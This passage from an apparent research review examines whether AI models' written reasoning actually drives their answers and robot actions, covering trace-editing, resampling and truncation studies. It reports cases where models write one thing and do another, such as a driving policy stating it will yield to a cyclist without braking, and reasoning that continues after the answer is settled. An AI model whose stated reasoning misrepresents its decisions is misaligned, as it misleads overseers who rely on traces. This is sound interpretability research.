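| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

The planned comparison was between the last two rows, where the policy received the same wrong instruction. Inserting the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8). Success should have been about the same if the movements did not depend on the trace's content. It rose on all ten tasks, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

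This is stronger evidence than the drop from 97.3% to 76.5% after swapping names in the trace, because success required achieving a goal that only the inserted trace still described. A flip-to-target rate likewise counts only a particular outcome. The effect ranged from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 points for turning on the stove.

Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct trace would restore nearly all the lost performance, leaving success 5 to 15 points below the normal rate. It was 38.0 points below. Under the rules they had set, this falsified their hypothesis that the policy identifies its target from the trace rather than the instruction.

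In response, they limited their claims to tasks where language alone determines the goal. They do not treat the 38-point shortfall as a measure of how much the instruction controls the robot, because some of it may come from giving the policy an instruction and a trace that contradict each other. Swapping names in the instruction alone lowered performance by 38.0 points, and swapping them in the trace alone lowered it by 20.8, but they do not conclude that the instruction matters more. They had planned to test this difference, but calculated beforehand that ten tasks would give them only a 39% chance of detecting it.

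The experiment also lacks a control like the harmless rewording in a typed edit. Trinh and colleagues had to run the policy a second time to insert a trace, with the markers around the trace duplicated. They checked how this procedure affected one movement, and the largest change was about a quarter the size of the movement's main component. They did not check how it affected success over whole episodes. If the other edits in the first version used the same procedure, their small effects suggest that it does little harm. An empty trace would also have been a useful control, because the inserted trace both removed wrong information and supplied the right information.

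### Names, directions and the camera

Object names in the trace may affect the policy more than direction words do because the camera already shows where objects are. If the trace puts the stove on the left when it is on the right, the image still shows its position, far more precisely than either word. But the image can't show which of ten possible goals the user wants, and the object name may supply that. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that leading policies rely on visual and spatial shortcuts.

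The instruction was still correct when Trinh and colleagues swapped names in the trace, so the policy could have recovered the names as well. That it often failed to do so is some evidence that it relies on names in the trace. However, we can't conclude that it would ignore a direction that appeared nowhere else. Many direction words are also irrelevant to the outcome. For example, a robot can turn a stove's knob without being told which side of the table the stove is on. (Trinh and colleagues call this edit a negation flip, but it reverses directions rather than adding or removing "not".)

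The effect of a wrong name also seems to depend on the scene. Trinh and colleagues rendered five episodes of the stove task in which they had swapped the names in the trace:

| "Stove" became | Was that object in the scene? | Did the robot turn on the stove? |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | No | Yes |
| Cream cheese box | Yes | No |
| Moka pot | No | Yes |
| Milk | No | Yes |
| Cream cheese | Yes | No |

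In both failures the robot went to the cream cheese, and in one it picked the cream cheese up. A wrong name may therefore do harm mainly when it refers to another object in the scene. Five episodes of one task can only suggest this. Most of the 29 names refer to objects that are absent from the Goal scene. Some swaps also change very little, because the list includes both "bowl" and "black bowl", and both "cabinet" and "wooden cabinet". If the pattern holds, the average loss combines many harmless swaps with a smaller number of very damaging ones.

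In a fairer comparison, each edit would point to another object that is actually in the scene. On a table with two identical bowls, one on each side, an experimenter could reverse the direction in the trace and count how often the robot reaches for the other bowl. With a bowl and a mug on the table, the experimenter could swap the object's name and count how often the robot reaches for the other object. In both tests, the instruction would have to leave the target open so that only the trace specified it.

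### A second test of the same policy

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also edited one kind of claim at a time in DeepThinkVLA's traces and found no loss from changing object names. They ran the same 100 episodes under every condition.

| Trace | Success (%) | Movement cycles with a different gripper command (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | – |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89 | 19.1 |
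| Object names changed | 87 | 25.8 |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88 | 24.2 |
| Claims about holding an object inverted | 87 | 26.7 |
| Chosen action inverted, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| No trace | 91 | 18.6 |

None of these success rates differs clearly from the original. The edits changed the gripper commands, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful edits did. No edit detectably changed how far the robot moved towards its target. The policy seems to have reacted to any change in the text, regardless of its meaning.

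For changed names, the 95% interval runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain, which excludes the 8.3-point loss that Trinh and colleagues found. The two results may still be compatible, because the loss in the earlier study came mostly from the Goal tasks, and the average depends on how many of those are included. Karnik and colleagues also used a harder version of LIBERO, which alters textures and lighting and adds distracting objects. Either way, their result is a good reason not to treat sensitivity to names as a general property of this policy.

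They then tried correcting the traces while the policy was writing them. A second model predicted whether each unfinished trace would turn out to be right, and steered the wording when the trace looked likely to go wrong. The table shows how often another model judged each kind of claim to be correct.

| Claim | Correct before steering (%) | Change after steering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot is holding an object | 69.3 | +20.9 |
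| Which action to take | 68.8 | +17.2 |
| Where things are | 82.2 | +0.7 |
| Which object is which | 94.4 | −1.3 |

The success rate over 1,509 episodes barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. This is good evidence that more accurate claims about grasping and actions did not help the robot. It is almost no evidence about whether more accurate names would help, because the names were nearly always right to begin with.

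The traces also predicted the gripper's movements poorly. When a trace included a plan to grasp or release something, the gripper moved as planned within the next ten steps 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and hardly moved in the other 76.1% of cases. Some of the cases with little movement may be consistent with the plan, since a robot may need several cycles to reach a bowl before grasping it. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the plan was to release or open, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

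### Policies that follow their traces more closely

Other policies respond more to the content of their traces. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA, a policy for picking up objects, in which researchers paired each trace with an instruction for a different task. The robot completed the trace's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none. They also cite an experiment with ECoT, an early policy of this kind, in which rewriting traces using human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

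The driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 also responded to corrections. In one scene, it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with reasoning about the arrow, the policy planned to slow down and stop. Its average distance from the correct path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. When they used their steering method on 300 difficult driving clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The method made the traces of both Alpamayo and DeepThinkVLA more accurate, but it improved only Alpamayo's behaviour.

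However, better driving does not show that a trace is faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. It uses 200 driving scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its reasoning had not improved or did not match the scene.

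To look for breaks between a trace and the resulting path, they asked five questions about each response:

- Does the description match the scene?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the chosen manoeuvre follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- Does the path fit the justification?

In a policy trained only to plan accurate paths, the written manoeuvre followed from the written justification in 95.5% of responses on German roads. The planned path carried out the manoeuvre in 73.6% of responses and fitted the justification in 59.1%, so the written steps agreed with each other much more often than with the path. Adding a reward for consistency raised the share of responses that passed all five checks from 43.4% to 61.4%, while the planned paths became slightly less accurate.

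Foutter and colleagues also added hazards to 66 driving images. When a cyclist appeared in the road, the policy they had trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but did not brake, although it had responded to corrected traces in Karnik and colleagues' tests. Training for consistency raised the share of responses in which both the reasoning and the path dealt with the hazard, but only from 4.6% for Alpamayo (about three scenes) to 7.6% (about five).

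Foutter and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a policy could choose its path from the image alone and still generate a trace that matches that path.

### Stopping the trace and checking the outcome

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, adapted the test of cutting a trace short to robots. ECoT writes its reasoning in fixed stages, including the task, a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the visible objects. They forced the policy to act after each stage *i* and compared that action with the one it chose after the full trace:

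AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. A large value means that the stages still to come affect the action.

The value was notably low when the policy had written no reasoning, which means its immediate action was already close to its final one. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they started from OpenVLA, which was not originally trained to write reasoning traces. The result is another sign that a policy can get much of the information it needs from the image and instruction.

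Each stage has its own kind of content, but the stages always come in the same order, so the test can't easily separate the effect of a stage's content from the effect of its position. If the action changes after the list of visible objects, the cause may be the objects or the trace being nearly complete. Duan and colleagues also measured changes in the action rather than in the outcome, and a small change in the hand's position could leave the outcome the same or make the robot miss an object.

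A robot may also name the right object in its plan and still fail to carry out the plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe a policy that plans to pick up the soup but grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, 100% of its written plans were correct, and most failures came from the movements. Wu and colleagues had the policy propose ten sequences of movements for each step of its plan, simulated the results, and used GPT-4o to find one that matched the plan. On new combinations of familiar tasks, this raised success by up to 15 points over earlier methods. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) instead trains a policy to act consistently with its reasoning, and reports better performance than earlier policies.

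A robot that doesn't pick up the object named in an edited trace may have tried to and failed, which is why Wu and colleagues' result matters for typed edits. Somov and colleagues' models similarly had trouble getting from a marking list to the right grade. An experimenter can check whether the robot is able to pick up the object by giving it a correct instruction and an unedited trace for that object. If the robot usually fails then too, the experimenter can learn little from its failure after the edit about whether it used the name.

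## Spatial relations and negations

Changing "left" to "right" in "The mug is left of the plate" reverses the claim, as does adding "not" to "The lamp is above the table". Each edit changes only one word, which makes spatial relations and negations convenient for edits that target one type of content.

Changing "left" to "right" puts the mug in a definite new place, whereas "not left of the plate" only rules out one place, so the mug could be to the right, above or below. A negation edit therefore implies a definite new answer only if the question has two possible answers or the problem states what follows from the negated claim. With yes-or-no questions, however, any disturbance that changes the answer also produces the implied one. The flip-to-target rate then gives no more information than a count of changed answers, and the experimenter has to rely on the rewording control.

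### Whether a stated relation is true

Most research on spatial relations in traces uses pictures, and much of it checks whether the model's description is true, not whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a picture shows a mug to the left of a plate, and a model writes this and answers "left". The statement is true, but the model may have taken its answer straight from the picture, in which case changing the written word would not change the answer. Another model might misread the picture, write "right", and then answer "right" because of that false statement. Comparing the trace with the picture would reveal the second model's error, but only editing the trace could show whether either model's answer depended on what it wrote.

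*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) checks whether models' reasoning traces are true. Its 899 test questions come from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph, which lists the objects in the photograph and the relations between them. Nine models wrote a trace before answering each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each trace from 0 to 1 for how well the scene graph supported it. A correct answer counted as a shortcut if its trace scored 0.5 or less. The table gives results for seven of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the scene graphs, wrote the reference traces in the last column.

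| Model | Accuracy (%) | Shortcuts among correct answers (%) | Trace length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on reference traces | 85.0 | 22.2 | 0.90 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 45.3 | 1.47 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 58.0 | 3.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 0.36 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 47.3 | 7.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 26.0 | 4.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 24.6 | 0.25 |

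High accuracy doesn't guarantee a well-supported trace, but "shortcut" is too strong a word for what the score shows. Under the scoring guide, a trace gets 0.5 if it is mostly grounded but has weak or missing support at some step, so the category includes traces that only left something out. A model that writes very little may still have examined the picture carefully. Scoring is also difficult for people. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.49, and two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.44.

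The dataset covers relations such as left, right, in front of, behind, above, below, next to and inside. However, 641 of the test questions begin with "left" or "right", and the other relations with separate results have at most 15 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76% of the "left" questions correctly, 83% of the "right" ones and 93% of the "in front of" ones. The last figure represents 14 questions out of 15, and its 95% interval of 70% to 99% includes the other two figures, so the difference may be due to chance. Sousa and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. They suggest that a model can guess what is in front of what from the objects that usually appear together, but needs the image to tell left from right.

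The answer to a question may not depend on the spatial words in it. For example, one question is whether there are any kittens to the right of some bread that is to the right of a knife. The photograph has no kittens, so the answer is no wherever the bread is. Changing "right" to "left" in a reasoning trace for this question would not change the answer, even if the model relied on every word of the trace.

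Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trace, Verify, and Correct*, also check whether the reasoning is true, but one claim at a time. They split the traces of InternVL3.5-8B into claims about whether an object exists, where it is in the picture, where two objects are relative to each other, and which is nearer. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real scenes, the model answered 51.1% of questions correctly when the picture supported every claim in the trace, and 34.4% when the picture contradicted at least one. The false claims may have caused some of the wrong answers, but a confusing picture could also have caused both the false claims and the wrong answers.

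The errors accumulate as the trace goes on. Yang and colleagues measured, at each point in a trace, the share of claims so far that were true:

true share = supported claims / (supported claims + contradicted claims)

This share fell steadily over the course of the trace on both RealWorldQA and GQA. Early mistakes may lead to later ones. Later claims may also be harder, since a model might first list the objects and then work out how they are arranged. The measure combines all four kinds of claim, so it can't separate these explanations.

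Yang and colleagues then tried correcting the traces. Their system uses an object detector and a depth estimator to find the first claim that reliable visual evidence contradicts. It gives this evidence to the model, which redoes the affected reasoning and the answer. On 200 RealWorldQA questions, the share of claims that people judged true rose from 82.1% to 92.5%, and accuracy rose from 45% to 57%.

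This comes closer to a test of dependence, but the model received both new information about the picture and a correction to its trace, so it could have answered from the new information alone. When Yang and colleagues asked models to revise their reasoning without new evidence, InternVL improved but Qwen and Llama got worse, so the evidence itself probably caused much of the effect. A useful control would be to give the model the same evidence without its old trace.

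### Changing the picture

*VisualFLIP* consists of 687 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, but a small change to one of them changes the correct answer. The main measure is the collapse rate, which shows how often a model fails to update its answer:

collapse rate = pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer to both pictures / pairs with at least one correct answer

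Excluding pairs that a model got entirely wrong keeps inability from counting as a failure to update. The table shows collapse rates for seven of the 24 models, grouped by what changed in the picture.

| Model | Count (%) | Visual property (%) | Spatial relation (%) | Logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.3 | 3.4 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.1 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
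| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 20.3 | 12.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 28.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 61.7 | 34.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 35.2 |

The logic category covers changes to a visible rule, such as the angle of a mirror or the rule a sorting robot follows, so it doesn't test how models handle the word "not". Spatial changes produced the highest collapse rate in 10 of the 12 closed models but the lowest in GPT-4o.

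These differences partly depend on how noticeable each change was. In a separate test with counts and spatial arrangements, models updated their answers more often as more of the relevant objects changed. Some models also changed their answers after irrelevant edits. GPT-5-mini gave a different answer after 81% of relevant edits and 40% of irrelevant edits of the same size. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the figures were 96% and 2%. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as in the sensitivity measure, gives 41 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 94 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

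None of this shows whether the models would depend on a written description. If changing a picture changes the answer, the model must have used the picture, but it may have answered from the picture directly or described it in its trace and answered from the description. Editing the trace and leaving the picture alone tests the words separately. The prompt told the models not to write out any reasoning, though some may have reasoned privately first.

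A second version of the test is a little more informative about written text. The model answered a question about the first picture and then saw the altered one in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its old answer in 39.2% of cases, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8% when it saw the pictures separately. (The two rates have slightly different denominators.) Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, going from 10.1% with separate pictures to 11.4% in the same conversation. For some models, then, their own earlier text can outweigh the picture they are shown, though the text in this test was an answer rather than a reasoning trace. Qwen3.6-Plus kept its old answer more often after a change in count (51.1%) than after a change in a spatial relation (32.5%).

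### Starting a trace with a false relation

Zhao, Shah and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about stated relations in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (ICML 2026), a study of vision-language models. They began the model's trace with a false statement about the picture and let the model continue. For example, if the question is where a cat is relative to a sofa, the trace restates the question and then puts the cat on the left when it is somewhere else. The model can still see the picture, so it can check the statement and reject it.

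Five open models, all built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, answered five sets of mostly spatial questions. Accuracy dropped substantially when their reasoning started with a false statement. In two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the probability of the correct option fell almost to zero. Accuracy partly recovered when the false statement ended with "But I think", and starting with a true statement raised accuracy above its normal level. A written relation can therefore strongly affect an answer even when the model can see the picture.

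Removing the reasoning had much less effect than falsifying it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the trace with an empty remark, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +6.2 points, depending on the model and question set. The models usually didn't need a trace, but a false one misled them, so an experimenter who only deleted text would have concluded that the trace hardly mattered. Similarly, in Trinh and colleagues' study of a robot policy, consistently wrong object names did more harm than random tokens.

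Zhao and colleagues also had another model check whether the conclusion of each trace matched the answer. They call this agreement "faithfulness" and explain that they mean nothing more by the word. When a trace began with a false statement, many of the correct answers contradicted the trace. The model would accept the false relation at the end of its reasoning, then choose the right option anyway. This happened most often in the models that best resisted the false statements, whose answers stayed accurate because they did not follow the trace.

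Reinforcement learning seems to encourage this. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose during training while agreement between trace and answer generally declined. Rewarding agreement as well as accuracy reversed the decline. But when the training also included both true and false hints, the model learned to follow the helpful hints rather than to tell which ones were true.

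Four closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and contradicted their traces less often. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhao and colleagues could not write directly into these models' traces. Instead, they put the false statement in the prompt and told the model to start its reasoning from it. Li and colleagues found that models follow a trace much less when it comes in a new request than when they are continuing their own reasoning, so the closed models may have had an easier test. This also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that training on false captions and false traces helped the model resist the captions more than the traces.

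The false statements have two shortcomings as tests of how each type of content affects the answer. First, they usually state an answer outright. If the options are left, right, above and below, a model that reads "the cat is to the left of the sofa" only has to copy the word "left". Asking for the colour of whatever is left of the sofa would be more demanding, because the model would have to use the relation to identify the object. Second, the study reports results by question set rather than by type of statement. Some false statements give a wrong count and others a wrong direction, but one question set contains both, so we can't compare the effects of the two types.

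Reversing directions in robot traces had little effect, but the robot often did not need the direction, whereas the picture questions asked for the spatial relation itself. The direct evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that stated spatial relations can affect the answer when the question depends on them. It doesn't show whether they affect it more or less than numbers or names do.

### Tests that involve negation

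There is even less evidence about negation, and the robot experiment's "negation flip" adds none, because it only reverses directions.

Zhao and colleagues' study contains a genuine example of a negated spatial relation. One question asks whether a lamp is above a table. The correct answer is yes, but the trace begins by stating that the lamp is not above the table. This is one of twelve question types in the set, and Zhao and colleagues do not report its results separately.

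Such a result would also be hard to interpret, because many models tend to answer yes. In Sousa and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 88% of the questions whose answer was yes and 67% of those whose answer was no. Adding a "not" would push such a model against this tendency, while removing one would push it further towards yes. An experimenter who made only one of these edits could mistake the tendency for an effect of negation.

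Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, use contradictions and altered operations, but to score the quality of traces. They cut a trace at some point and have a model write a different continuation with a particular kind of error. There are five kinds: a wrong operation, a swapped concept, a false generalisation, steps in the wrong order, and a contradiction of something already established. A model then sees the original and the faulty continuation and chooses the better one. The score for a trace with L steps is

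F = [1 / (|E| (L − 1))] × Σ 1[the model prefers the original]

where E is the set of error types and the sum runs over every cutting point and every type of error.

In one geometry problem, the faulty continuation uses the wrong side of a triangle as the hypotenuse and gets 10 instead of √51. This resembles an operator edit, but the model rewrites everything after the cut, so more than one thing changes. The score also measures which continuation a model prefers, not whether its own answer would change. Sun and colleagues average over error types, so they report no separate effect for contradictions or operations. *PRMBench* (2025) also inserts contradictory steps into solutions, but uses them to test models that grade reasoning.

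Two studies examine negation without editing the trace. *Not What You Meant* (2026) checks whether models' traces on logic problems contain claims that conflict with a certified solution. Like Sousa and colleagues' test, this measures truth, and a trace can fail even if the final answer is right. The problems show that the meaning of "not" can depend on the rules of the logic. One problem includes three statements in a loop, where each holds if the next does not. If the first is true, the second must be false, so the third is true and the first must be false. Assuming the first is false also leads to a contradiction. Under the convention the problem specifies, all three are undefined. If an experimenter removed a "not" from a trace about such a problem, the implied answer would depend on which convention applied.

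*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares a model's internal values at the last word of a prompt with and without a negation. The difference was much the same across questions with quite different answers (average cosine similarity of 0.853 at layer 22, where 1 means identical directions). Subtracting the average difference from the negated prompt's values restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This suggests that the model carries a general signal that something is negated and works out the alternative answer afterwards. Nobody seems to have tried the same subtraction at a "not" in a reasoning trace, where it would be a way to remove the negation without changing the text.

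Somov and colleagues edited true-or-false entries in marking lists. This may be the closest thing to a negation edit with a known consequence, though a list entry is easier to find than a "not" in a paragraph. Some of Jia and Mu's edits to Gemma's traces contradict premises or reverse the logic, which can be done with or without a "not".

No one appears to have published an experiment that adds or removes only a "not" in a model's own reasoning trace and measures how often the answer changes to match.

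### How to isolate a "not"

Deduction problems would suit such an experiment, because the facts and rules determine every conclusion. Two existing collections, ProofWriter and ProntoQA, have this form. Here is a made-up problem in the same style:

> Fen is an orrel. Orrels are not vim. Anything that is vim lives in Tarn. Anything that is not vim lives in Osk. Wix lives in Pell. Where does Fen live?

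A model might write:

> Fen is an orrel, so Fen is not vim. Anything that is not vim lives in Osk, so Fen lives in Osk.

The experimenter would remove the first "not", delete everything after that sentence, and let the model continue from "Fen is an orrel, so Fen is vim." The implied answer is now Tarn. The fact about Wix adds a third town, and therefore a second possible wrong answer, so that the flip-to-target rate can distinguish following the edit from making some other error. Half of the problems should start with orrels that are vim, so that the experimenter adds a "not" as often as they remove one.

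*LOGicalThought* (2025) suggests a good control. It tests logical reasoning by rewriting statements with either a single negation, which reverses the correct label, or a double negation, which preserves it. It edits the statements a model has to judge, but the same two edits would work in a trace. "It is not true that Fen is vim" could replace "Fen is not vim" as a rewording, and "It is not true that Fen is not vim" could replace "Fen is vim". If the double negation changed answers as often as the single one, the model would be reacting to the extra "not" rather than to its meaning.

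The model could still reread "Orrels are not vim" in the prompt. Some problems should therefore require it to combine several facts to work out whether Fen is vim, so that the negated conclusion appears only in the trace. For activation patching, the two versions of the sentence also need the same number of tokens. Replacing "not" with "also" would usually keep the number the same, whereas deleting "not" would shift every token after it.

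The same problem can test a spatial relation with a small change. The premises could be that orrels sleep west of a river, that those who sleep west of it live in Osk, and that those who sleep east of it live in Tarn. Changing "west" to "east" in the trace then also implies Tarn. The number of steps, the position of the edit and the possible answers stay the same, so a difference between the two flip-to-target rates would be much harder to attribute to one set of problems being more difficult.

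## Plans, doubts and narration

Numbers, names and relations are facts that later steps can use. A trace also contains sentences that steer the reasoning or comment on it, such as "I will count all the eggs first", "Wait, that can't be right" or "So the answer is still 22". Typed edits work poorly on these sentences because changing one, like changing the plan in the egg trace, seldom implies a particular new answer. So researchers often let the model write something else at that point and observe how the reasoning continues.

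### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence in this way:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new version of the sentence.
2. Keep only the continuations whose new version differs in meaning from the original, according to an automatic similarity score.
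3. Compare their answers with the answers the model gives when it continues from the original sentence.

The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. For example, the sentence matters if the model answers 22 in 90% of continuations from the original but only 60% of continuations from its replacements, and it doesn't matter if the figure is 90% in both cases.

In a follow-up, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a trace requires resampling, because the text up to any sentence allows many continuations and the trace contains only one of them.

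Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences of traces for mathematics problems into eight categories. The examples here are made up.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | "I need to find how many eggs Mara can sell." |
| Plan | "I will count all the eggs first." |
| Recalled fact | "Each tray holds 6 eggs." |
| Calculation | "4 × 6 = 24." |
| Uncertainty | "Wait, did I include the cracked eggs?" |
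| Summary of results | "So there are 24 eggs, and 2 have cracked." |
| Check | "Let me verify: 22 + 2 = 24." |
| Final answer | "The answer is 22." |

Calculations were the most common category, at 32.7% of sentences, followed by recalled facts (20.1%), plans (15.5%) and uncertainty (14.0%). Plans and expressions of uncertainty generally had the largest effects on the answer.

In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first answered 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Over sentences 6 to 12, the model became steadily less likely to reach 19. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. It calculated 419,430, found that this needs 19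 binary digits, noticed the conflict with its earlier answer and eventually worked out where the extra digit had come from.

In sentence 12, the model had expressed doubt about 20. To trace the effects of that doubt, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the change in later sentences. Blocking sentence 12 had a marked effect on sentence 43, where the model noticed the conflict, and on sentence 66, where it explained the mistake. The researchers caution that blocking attention gives the model an unnatural input.

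### Why a plan can matter more than a calculation

Resampling measures a sentence's effect on everything the model writes afterwards. In the egg problem, the model might replace its plan with "I will work out how many good eggs are in each tray", then wrongly subtract 2 eggs from every tray and answer 16. If resampling starts just before "4 × 6 = 24", the model will probably do the same multiplication again, so the calculation gets a lower score than the plan even if the answer depends on the calculation.

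Deleting tokens from a finished trace leaves the later text in place. If that text includes "4 × 6 = 24" and "24 − 2 = 22", the answer depends little on the plan that led to those steps. This fits Singh and Hakkani-Tür's finding that pruning removed narration such as "we need to" much earlier than digits and operators.

Forcing an immediate answer also favours calculations, which scored highest when Bogdan and colleagues measured importance this way. The test missed the importance of sentence 13, presumably because the model had chosen a better method but not yet used it. The ranking of plans and calculations therefore depends on whether the test lets the model act on the plan.

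Du and colleagues object that the KL score doesn't show whether a sentence made the original answer more or less likely, and that it can rise because of shifts among answers that don't matter. They also note that the score becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because there are then few replacements with a different meaning to compare. This problem probably affects routine calculations more than plans.

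Their own measure, the change in the chance of reaching the original answer, gives a somewhat different ranking. They applied it to Qwen3-1.7B with extended reasoning on and off. In correct traces with extended reasoning off, expressions of uncertainty and checks were most often consequential, meaning that they shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points. With it on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were most often consequential. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the statement of the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model often formed its answer at the end. Doubts thus rank high in both studies, but plans rank high only in the first.

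### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues also tested whether a reader can tell from the text alone which steps affect the answer. They asked four Qwen models to read traces and rate each step from −1 to 1 by how much it changed the chance of the final answer. They also trained versions of the same four models, called critics, on measured values for other traces.

Du and colleagues scored each judge on how well it ranked consequential steps above the rest, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02, because consequential steps are rare. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels depend on estimates of each step's importance from only 50 continuations. To find a realistic maximum score, they used half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half.

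The best untrained judge scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The trained critics did better, mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer:

| Measure | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling for that score | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 72% |

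The critics did well on wrong answers partly because they could point to the final answer. In correct traces, they rarely found the steps that led the model to the solution. Larger critics did little better, which suggests that much of the information needed to find those steps isn't in the text.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that simple probes can reliably identify important sentences from a model's internal activations. The importance labels came from resampling, so the probes predict importance as resampling measures it and, like resampling, rate plans as more important than routine calculations.

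### Writing on after the answer is settled

A trace may continue to read like reasoning after the model has settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in traces from nine open models on seven sets of questions. After each step, they used the logit lens, which feeds a layer's internal values directly into the model's output stage to see which words those values favour. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

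The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. This figure depends on how the test defines commitment. The test tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one looks undecided.

Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common (58.0%) was the "confabulated step", where the internal signal barely changes while the model keeps writing. They report that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but that follows almost directly from the definition.

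Cutting the trace is a better test of whether these steps matter. Li and colleagues chose traces with only one type of disagreement, cut each at a confabulated step and asked the model for its answer. They then cut the same trace one or two steps away from that point and compared accuracy.

| Questions | Traces | Accuracy compared with a nearby cut (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 |
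| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 400 | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 161 | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 400 | −4.5 |

The last three differences could be due to chance. Across all 2,088 traces, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than after a nearby cut and 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. Li and colleagues conclude that much of this text is not needed to reach the answer.

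The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, however, because they cut the trace at the confabulated step where the model gave the correct answer its highest probability. Cutting there should produce more correct answers than cutting at a random step, whatever the later text contributes. They also compared one cut with another rather than with the complete trace, so the gain does not show that the model could have stopped there without losing accuracy.

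In a second experiment, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of cutting by keeping the rest of the trace and replacing a confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Over 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. This is more convincing evidence that the model was not using the confabulated steps, but the small loss from replacing other steps also shows that a model can usually do without any one step if the others remain. On PrOntoQA, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the label does not reliably identify steps the model can do without.

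The results for "hidden reasoning" are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues use this label when the probability of the answer jumps between two steps but the trace does not state the answer. They expected that cutting the trace before such a jump would lower accuracy, because the model would lose computation it still needed. Instead, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than after a nearby cut.

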